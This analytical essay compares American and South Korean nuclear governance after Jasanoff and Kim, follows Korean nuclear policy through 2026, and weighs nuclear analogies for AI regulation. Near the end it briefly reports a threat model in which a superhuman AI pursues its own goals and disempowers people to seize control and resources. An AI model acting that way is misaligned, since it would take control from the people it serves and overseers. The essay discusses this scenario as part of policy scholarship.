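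Kyŏngju also accepted only the less radioactive waste. The state had decided before the vote to handle spent fuel separately, and South Korea, like the United States, still has no permanent repository for it. Kyŏngju's success is therefore not directly comparable to the failure of Yucca Mountain, which was meant to hold spent fuel.

The 1987 constitution, written for a democracy, kept a clause requiring the state to develop the economy through scientific innovation. Kim later found the same vision in stem-cell research. Well before the Hwang scandal, feminists, environmentalists and other activists began campaigning for stricter control of biotechnology because they feared that the drive for industrial competitiveness would override democracy and the public interest. They failed to displace the official vision. Part of the left did not help them, because left-wing nationalists had long shared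 the aim of national development and mainly faulted the military governments for relying on America.

### The two countries side by side

| | United States | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| What nuclear power was for | Showing that the state could make a dangerous technology serve peace | Making the nation strong, prosperous and self-reliant |
| The danger officials stressed | Accidents, the spread of weapons and public fear | Staying poor and dependent on foreigners |
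| Where people fought over it | Licensing hearings and federal courts | Streets, local votes and, after 1987, the National Assembly |
| How disputes ended | Rulings for the regulator, then deadlock over waste | Cancelled sites, then payment to a willing host |
| What made official claims credible | Surviving challenge by opposing lawyers and experts | The state's record of delivering growth, and outside endorsement |

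The first two rows explain most of the others. An official who thinks of a reactor mainly as a hazard can defend a delay as caution, but one who thinks of it mainly as a step out of poverty would see the delay itself as harmful.

American plaintiffs usually challenged a particular licence or rule and had to argue in the regulator's terms. Korean protesters in the 1990s had few formal ways to bring such challenges, so they disputed the government's right to impose a site at all. This made their protests more disruptive, and they won more often on waste sites than American plaintiffs did in court.

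The last row concerns what Jasanoff calls civic epistemology, which is how a nation publicly tests and accepts the knowledge claims it uses in collective decisions. Americans tend to trust a claim about risk after opponents have challenged it in public, and they prefer it to include numbers. The Korean state relied more on its record and on respected outsiders, such as the international experts it invited in 1988. The contrast is useful but not absolute, since American regulators also asked judges to trust their expertise, and a geological finding gave the Korean government its reason to retreat at Kurŏp.

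Jasanoff and Kim reach a mixed verdict on democracy in both countries. Americans had many more ways to object, but experts defined the risks. South Koreans gained the power to stop a local project but little say over whether the nation should pursue nuclear development. The verdict seems fair for 2009, though California's ban on new reactors is an exception.

### Other explanations

South Korea's military rulers could jail opponents, which no doubt helped them build reactors. But 13 of the 20 reactors operating in 2009 had opened after the first free presidential election, in December 1987. Authoritarian rule may explain how the programme started, but it cannot explain why elected governments of both left and right continued it.

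State ownership mattered throughout, because a state utility can borrow cheaply and does not have to convince private investors that a reactor will be profitable. The difficulty of convincing investors stopped many American orders. But ownership only gives a government the means to carry out its policy, whether or not that policy favors nuclear power.

Engineers favour standardized construction as an explanation. A company that builds one design repeatedly keeps its suppliers and learns from its mistakes, whereas American utilities ordered many different designs from competing firms. According to Edaily, a Korean business daily, South Korea managed costs and schedules on its current large reactor, the APR1400, by building it repeatedly. Standardization probably explains much of the difference in cost. It is also more compatible with Jasanoff and Kim's account than it seems, because South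 Korea adopted a standard design partly to stop depending on foreign ones.

South Korea also has almost no oil or gas and little good coal. The oil shocks of the 1970s hurt it badly, and nuclear fuel is cheap to import and easy to store. Fuel scarcity seems the strongest of the four explanations. But Taiwan had the same shortage, along with an authoritarian government until the late 1980s, a state utility, American reactors and a secret weapons programme. It closed its last working reactor in May 2025. The party that had opposed the dictatorship had made a nuclear-free island part of its programme. Taiwan never developed a reactor industry like South Korea's, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of a national vision, but it suggests that scarce fuel and a strong state were not enough to sustain nuclear power.

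### Has the vision lasted?

In December 2009, six months after "Containing the Atom" appeared, a Korean consortium won a contract to build four reactors at Barakah in the United Arab Emirates, all of which now operate. A second big export order, for the Dukovany plant in the Czech Republic, followed in the 2020s. South Korea, which had bought its first reactor as a finished product, had become an exporter of reactors, much as its planners in the 1970s had hoped.

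The Fukushima disaster of March 2011 led to more regulatory reform in South Korea than Chernobyl had. That October the government created the Nuclear Safety and Security Commission, which took over safety regulation from the ministry that also promoted nuclear research. In 2012 it emerged that staff at the Kori-1 reactor had concealed a total loss of power, and investigators then found that suppliers had forged safety certificates for thousands of parts.

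President Moon Jae-in came close to abandoning the vision. In June 2017, at a ceremony to close Kori-1, he announced that South Korea would phase out nuclear power. He left the public to decide whether to finish two reactors already under construction, then called Shin-Kori 5 and 6. A panel of 471 citizens studied the question for about a month, and 59.5 per cent of them voted to finish the reactors. But 53.2 per cent also wanted the country to reduce its use of nuclear power, and Moon followed both recommendations.

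Moon campaigned against nuclear power and won the presidency, and most members of a carefully informed panel agreed with his direction. Jasanoff and Kim's account would not have led a reader to expect either. But Moon kept promoting Korean reactors to foreign buyers, including the Czechs. He still treated nuclear power as an industry worth having, though no longer as the country's future source of electricity.

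His successor, Yoon Suk Yeol, cancelled the phase-out in 2022. An electricity plan completed in early 2025 called for two more large reactors and a small one by 2038. Lee Jae-myung, who belongs to Moon's party, became president that June, but his government confirmed the plan in January 2026. In June the state nuclear company chose Yeongdeok for the large reactors and Gijang, in Busan, for the small one. The selection committee called stable power "essential for securing national competitiveness", according to World Nuclear News' *Sites selected for Korean nuclear new build* (2026). The first of the two reactors that Moon's panel had saved, now called Saeul 3, was complete by September. Its completion followed what *Saeul 3's Nine-Year Nuclear Odyssey to Operation* (Patel, 2026) calls an "extraordinary interruption in national nuclear policy".

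Lee's government may go further than Yoon's. In July it was considering four more reactors, two at Yeonggwang and two at Ulju, to supply planned chip factories and AI data centres. Officials estimated in August that the factories, data centres and related projects would need about 260 terawatt-hours a year, more than 40 per cent of what the country generated in 2025. The energy minister called electricity a national security asset (Lee Jun-hee, *Megaproject Electricity Demand to Grow by 38GW*, 2026).

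This language resembles that of Park's speeches. But a government facing so much new demand for power might turn to reactors even without an inherited vision, and Lee changed course soon after the demand forecasts rose. The timing weakens the demand explanation, though, because the factories need power sooner than new reactors can supply it. Nam (2026) raised this timing problem in July, in *Gov't rush on new nuclear power plants for chip cluster unrealistic*.

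Lee's government also promised a public deliberation before deciding. It planned to ask a citizens' panel for the highest and lowest share of the country's electricity that it would accept from nuclear power, not just whether it was for or against nuclear power. By late November the process had broken down. Three experts who favoured expansion withdrew, and the organisers had to replace a public debate with a briefing, where neutral experts struggled to answer questions. According to Hankyoreh 21's *Nuclear Deliberation Breaks Down* (2026), the sides disagreed over whether to plan to 2040 or 2050. The choice matters because a reactor approved now might contribute little by 2040 but a great deal by 2050.

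South Korea is also pursuing military uses of nuclear technology again. In October 2025 President Trump approved its plan to build nuclear-powered submarines, which surprised many analysts, according to KEI (2026), a Washington institute that studies Korea. In a joint statement in November, the United States also supported a process that could let South Korea enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel, although it had blocked reprocessing in 1976.

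The vision of nuclear power as national development has lasted in industrial policy and official language, but much less so as a view the whole nation shares. Since 2017 South Korea has reversed its policy on domestic reactors at least twice, and both major parties have had to argue for their positions.

### Korean companies and American reactors

"Containing the Atom" implied that if the United States began building reactors again, it might need help from countries, such as South Korea, that had never stopped. This has partly come true. The Korean company Doosan Enerbility has made reactor vessels and steam generators for Westinghouse's AP1000, the design that Georgia Power built at Vogtle. The U.S. Department of Energy has meanwhile offered $17.5 billion in loans to rebuild an American supply chain.

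On 30 September 2026, the two governments announced a much larger arrangement, a $120 billion framework for eight large reactors in the United States, paid for from South Korea's pledge to invest $200 billion there. According to World Nuclear News' *USA, South Korea targeting six AP1000 and two APR1400 units* (2026), six would be Westinghouse reactors and two would be Korean, the first Korean-designed reactors in the country. The US government had preferred to use only the Westinghouse design.

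The framework is not binding, and the governments have not named the sites. Korean companies may also buy a stake in Westinghouse, but Jo (2026) points out in *Why Korea's industrial giants want a piece of Westinghouse* that this would not guarantee them any construction work. South Korea's firmest role so far is to provide the money. That money may now help Westinghouse sell reactors in the United States, as American export loans helped it sell them to South Korea in the 1970s and 1980s.

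The terms also show how far South Korea is from self-reliance. Westinghouse had long claimed that the APR1400 contains its technology, and the Korean utilities settled the dispute in January 2025. They now need a one-time waiver from Westinghouse to build their own design in the United States. In return, Westinghouse would receive licence fees, services and fuel contracts worth about $2 billion for each Korean reactor.

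## What the two histories suggest about nuclear analogies for AI

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was a precedent for regulating AI, as the historian Röhrlich recounts in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. The IAEA, founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Others compare AI with the bomb, or AI regulation with reactor regulation. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sorts them into four problem areas. *Containing the Atom* is much more relevant to some of these areas than to others.

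### Four analogies

One group of works draws its analogies from the 1940s, when governments first tried to control the atom. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have taken over all dangerous nuclear activities, but the Soviet Union rejected it. In 2024, Emery-Xu and colleagues wrote that they think AI may need international control on that scale. The same year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a different 1940s model for AI, the Manhattan Project. Jasanoff and Kim's American history begins in 1953, so it offers little help with these analogies.

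Other writers borrow the theory of deterrence. Under mutual assured destruction, each superpower held back because the other could destroy it in return. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival states could sabotage each other's AI infrastructure, so that none would risk racing to build superintelligence. "Containing the Atom" is only loosely relevant to this proposal. Jasanoff and Kim observe that Americans never agreed on containing nuclear weapons, but they offer no theory of how armed rivals behave.

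The two histories are more useful for thinking about international bodies. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), named after Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace", would have member states regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits and keep essential inputs such as chips from states that don't join. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency to monitor national rules, and would let only countries that comply import the best chips. Jasanoff and Kim's histories are relevant to anyone designing a successor to Atoms for Peace, because they treat Eisenhower's offer as American statecraft and follow what one recipient, South Korea, made of it.

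The article is also directly relevant to domestic safety rules and liability. Belfield suggests that companies might first notify a regulator of a large training run, then submit a case that it is acceptably safe, as the builders of nuclear plants do, and eventually need permission both to train a model and to release it. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, one of three major AI proposals in Congress in December 2026, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* from the publication Transformer. The owner of a finished reactor similarly needs approval before operating it, though the bill may not be based on reactor law. On liability, Trout (2024) draws on nuclear law, which often makes the operator responsible for any accident, caps what it owes and requires insurance or a government guarantee.

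### Is the comparison any use?

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues for dropping the analogy, for three reasons. AI is a general-purpose technology, useful across the economy, while the most consequential use of fission is a weapon. AI also has no input as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium. And a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, whereas the strategic value of AI rises gradually with its performance.

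Belfield disputes the second reason. He notes that each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the supply chain for AI chips have only one to three. The AI Frontiers article acknowledges that the chip industry is concentrated but predicts that this will be temporary, and it points to smuggling and more efficient algorithms. It is probably right about the long run. Control over chips may give governments some years of influence, but a trained model is a file that can be copied, unlike plutonium.

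Their third reason oversimplifies even the case of nuclear weapons. In 1976 the United States pressed South Korea to give up a plant that would only have separated plutonium, because even that would have brought the country closer to a bomb.

All three reasons are also much weaker objections to domestic licensing than to non-proliferation. The AI Frontiers article recommends as a model the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves drugs before companies may sell them, so someone could accept the article's whole argument and still vote for Schiff's bill.

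Hatz replies that an analogy can teach through differences. After researchers worked out why inspectors could not track software as they track uranium, they turned to chips, which inspectors can count. The failure of the Baruch Plan is a reason to avoid proposals that lock in one country's lead. Radical nuclear proposals from the 1940s also make it easier to discuss radical proposals now. This is a good reply, but the review could hardly have reached a different verdict, because Hatz included only works that engage with a nuclear case and make recommendations for AI. That leaves out most people who think the comparison is worthless. The search also covered only English-language works, so it missed any lessons that Koreans have drawn in Korean from their own reactors.

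In *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser use nuclear history as a warning. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to stop publishing on fission, and some journals agreed to hold papers back. Soviet physicists noticed the gap in the American journals, took it as confirmation that a bomb was possible, and pressed Moscow harder to act. After the war, American law classified whole categories of nuclear information by default. The FBI harassed scientists who wanted civilian control, and their lawyers often could not see the evidence against them. The Soviet Union got the bomb anyway, with the help of spies. Aidinoff and Kaiser think excessive secrecy arguably sped up the arms race, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants a Manhattan Project for AI.

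Jasanoff and Kim draw no lessons for AI in "Containing the Atom". The next four inferences apply premises from the article to AI.

### Whose nuclear governance?

On Jasanoff and Kim's account, the United States mainly wanted to contain nuclear power, while South Korea mainly wanted to use it for national development, so "govern AI like nuclear power" is an incomplete instruction. An American might take it to mean licensing hearings, while a Korean might take it to mean a state utility that acquires foreign designs and learns to do without them. Their governments could sign the same declaration and then adopt very different policies.

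People who invoke nuclear governance could answer that they mean the international part, which is more uniform. South Korea signed the same Non-Proliferation Treaty as other states without nuclear weapons and admits inspectors from the same agency. But Röhrlich writes that most proliferation crises were disputes about where to draw the line between peaceful and dangerous uses, and that the line came out of political, legal and technical negotiation. Washington and Seoul were still negotiating over reprocessing in 2025, half a century after South Korea joined the treaty. Countries can share rules while disagreeing about their purpose, but the disagreement returns whenever somebody has to interpret the rules.

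### Falling behind as the main risk

South Korean nuclear planners worried mainly that their country would stay poor and dependent. A government that thinks about AI this way could sincerely promise to take risk seriously and mean by that the risk of having too little AI. South Korea's AI policy is the natural place to test this.

Much of that policy fits. President Lee Jae-myung made AI leadership a top priority when he took office in June 2025, and he gave a new presidential post to Ha Jung-woo, a former AI chief at the technology company NAVER. The Diplomat's *South Korea's Sovereign AI Gambit* (2025) calls Ha the country's most vocal advocate of "sovereign AI", roughly AI that a nation can build and run for itself. According to the Korea Economic Institute's *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI*, the government planned to give all 51 million residents a free chatbot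 in December 2026, with no usage limits and running on Korean models.

South Korea's main AI law, the AI Basic Act, took effect on 22 January 2026 (Stimson Center, *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*). Shim Zeeseop, who oversees AI legislation at the science ministry, said that it "balances two key values", the growth of the industry and safe, trustworthy use. Hitachi Vantara's *Skepticism as South Korea tackles AI regulation*, which quotes Shim, describes the law as partly industrial policy, with national plans, research funding and help with training data. The law also requires companies to label AI-generated content and puts duties on "high-impact" systems in fields such as health care and energy. But Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act* notes that it leaves most systems unregulated and caps fines at 30 million won, about $21,000. A fine of that size would matter little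 to a large company. Min, in *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite*, argues that the government's draft decree for applying the law favored industry so heavily that regulation became "largely symbolic".

Other evidence fits less well. South Korea had a comprehensive AI law in force while the US Congress was still debating bills. It hosted an international summit on AI in May 2024 and created an institute for AI safety research, according to CSIS's *AI Security Strategy and South Korea's Challenges*. Opponents can also organise now, which they could not do under Park Chung Hee. Companies say the country must not miss its "golden opportunity" to develop AI. Korean civil society fears missing the same opportunity to govern it, according to APC, an international network of digital-rights groups.

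In preliminary work for the Harvard Korea Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* (2026), the political scientist Taegyun Lim divides the country's AI policies into developmental ones, which promote AI capabilities, and regulatory ones, which govern how people develop and use AI. Two other researchers at the institute study resistance to AI in schools and the dispute over "sovereign AI", which one of them calls a commercialised and politicised notion. South Korea appears to put development first, but it also regulates AI.

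Self-reliance is also a long way off. Son, a reporter for DigitalToday, describes a survey of 38 experts by the Korea Information Society Development Institute, a state-funded research body. The survey concluded that South Korea depends on foreign suppliers, from chips to applications, and cannot do without them in the short term, so the institute recommends aiming for "minimum dependence". Meanwhile, OpenAI is buying Korean chips, and chip companies are planning data centres for it in South Korea. IVA's *Global Outlook*, from the Swedish academy of engineering, describes the government as moving in two opposite directions at once. The nuclear history suggests that they may not be opposite, since South Korea built its own reactor industry from foreign designs.

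South Korea is not alone in fearing that it will fall behind, which is a serious problem for the inference. Bareis and Katzenbach (2022) compared the AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany, and found that all four present AI as inevitable, disruptive and in need of political leadership. Trump's order on building reactors also refers to a global AI race. If governments everywhere talk like this, ordinary competition explains most of it, and the legacy of "atoms for development" explains less. Falling behind may also no longer be South Korea's main fear. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026), a study of delivery robots in Seoul, describes a state that has moved from catching up in established industries to creating new markets. The inference is still a useful warning about what officials may mean by "risk", but nobody could have predicted South Korea's AI policy from its nuclear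 history alone.

### Objections that nobody answers

The Price-Anderson Act's cap on liability and the Supreme Court's ruling on Three Mile Island both let the American nuclear industry proceed even though officials had not persuaded the people who objected.

Nuclear-style rules for AI could work in the same way. Several works in Hatz's review recommend that regulators or developers set acceptable levels of risk in advance, and some recommend requiring developers to prove that they stay below those levels. Somebody has to choose the levels and decide which harms count. At a hearing on the probability of a catastrophic cyberattack, an illustrator would have little chance to object that developers trained a model on her work and that its output now competes with hers.

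Liability caps and risk calculations have merits, though. If a company with unlimited liability causes a disaster, it goes bankrupt and its victims may get very little, while a capped scheme with compulsory insurance pays them something. After the accident at Three Mile Island, insurers paid the living expenses of families who had left the area. Risk assessment can also help critics by exposing weaknesses. Most people who object to an AI model today have no hearing at which to raise their objections. A law that required approval before release might give them one, if it let outsiders take part.

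Aidinoff and Kaiser describe a case in which officials did let the public take part. In 1976 the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on experiments that Harvard and MIT scientists wanted to do in the city, combining DNA from different organisms. A local review board then met twice a week through the autumn and questioned the scientists. It went beyond the federal rules by asking for a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections. The council passed an ordinance in February 1977, and Cambridge became a centre of the biotechnology industry. The case shows that a technology can still develop after a public hearing, though one prosperous university city proves little about AI, which affects people everywhere.

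### Restraint for other countries

Eisenhower promoted peaceful uses of atomic energy while the American arsenal grew, and Jasanoff and Kim read his "Atoms for Peace" speech partly as an effort to protect the country's image. Röhrlich adds that Eisenhower used the speech to claim leadership of the new nuclear order, and that it drew public attention away from the military uses. A powerful state that proposes limits on AI may likewise intend them mainly for other countries.

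Some current proposals invite this suspicion. Under "Chips for Peace", the members would decide who gets advanced chips, and most of the important members would already have them. Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies train the most advanced models in a joint project. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. They think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading.

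*Apocalyptic imaginaries*, a study of how people talk about nuclear weapons and military AI, finds that governance of both increasingly favours managing risk and preventing proliferation over disarmament or outright bans. Smaller states exempt themselves too. South Korea's AI law, for example, does not cover national defence.

Still, unequal restraint can be worthwhile. Some of the people who built the nuclear order doubted they could stop the bomb from spreading, yet only nine states have it today. South Korea gave up its weapons programme under pressure and got a reactor industry. The AI proposals also start with domestic limits. Belfield's first steps would bind companies in the countries that adopt them, and Schiff's bill would restrain American developers. Whether a government accepts limits on its own military AI is a better test of its sincerity.

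### States and companies

All four inferences start from an article about states, but private companies lead the development of AI. The 2009 definition called imaginaries "nation-specific", which would exclude a company like OpenAI. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, applies the concept to companies anyway, by comparing essays about the future that Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published in late 2024. Barkett finds that the two essays share rhetorical moves. Each author, for instance, denies being a prophet and then prophesies, and each implies that companies like his are indispensable without presenting them as businesses. Barkett concedes that companies lack a state's democratic mandate and coercive power, but argues that the essays serve the same function as a government's science policy, because they present one institution as the rightful steward of the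 future.

Barkett attributes the 2015 definition to the 2009 article, and the slip matters because only the later wording clearly covers companies. Even under that wording, two essays show what two executives want people to believe, but not that anyone else has adopted the vision. Barkett acknowledges that the method does not measure how readers respond.

But the contrast between state-run nuclear technology and company-run AI is less sharp than it looks. The state ran the bomb program and South Korea's nuclear utility, but in the United States private companies ordered the reactors, under a liability limit that Congress set for them. Jasanoff and Kim's concept accounts for this arrangement because it covers what governments do for companies as well as what governments build. The same approach should work for AI wherever companies need something from the state, such as electricity, chips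 or permission to release a model, but it will miss decisions that a company can make alone.

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, use the concept to compare three camps in the debate about AI risk: people who fear that AI will destroy humanity, people who want to speed it up, and critics who focus on present harms such as surveillance and bias. They argue that each camp treats the course of AI as more or less fixed, and that this narrows the policies people consider. They use only one text per camp, which is little evidence that any of these visions is collective. National strategies are better evidence because governments adopt and fund them. But *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on AI sovereignty, cautions that a strategy shows an institution's ambitions, and that researchers need other evidence of what the institution carries out and whether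 the public can challenge it.

### Jasanoff on AI

In the Harvard Gazette's 2024 podcast *Is AI friend or foe?*, Jasanoff said that people describe the promises of AI in detail but are vague about the threat, and rarely explain how extinction would come about. She called this an "imbalance in the imagination". Her complaint has less force now, because the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has given an account of how the harm would happen. In a 2025 text that Oldenburg and Papyshev analyse, the institute argues that an AI more capable than humans would pursue its own goals and disempower people to secure control and resources, though others may find this unconvincing.

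Jasanoff also said that Americans invest in accelerators and neglect brakes. Her example was waste, which society began to manage long after it began producing things, and only after "some really big disasters". She counted the nuclear waste around American weapons plants among these disasters. Martin Wattenberg, a computer scientist on the same podcast, replied that a safe driver also needs a clear view and a dashboard, and he wants researchers to build the equivalents for AI. Jasanoff agreed about the need to watch closely but asked whose job it would be. She also wanted people considering what AI promises to ask who would benefit and who might lose.

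Jasanoff's remark that promise tends to drown out fear in America is hard to reconcile with "Containing the Atom", in which the American state organises nuclear power around containing danger. She may regard nuclear power as an exception because it followed the atomic bombing of two cities. If so, the American half of the paper's comparison is a doubtful guide to how the United States will treat AI.
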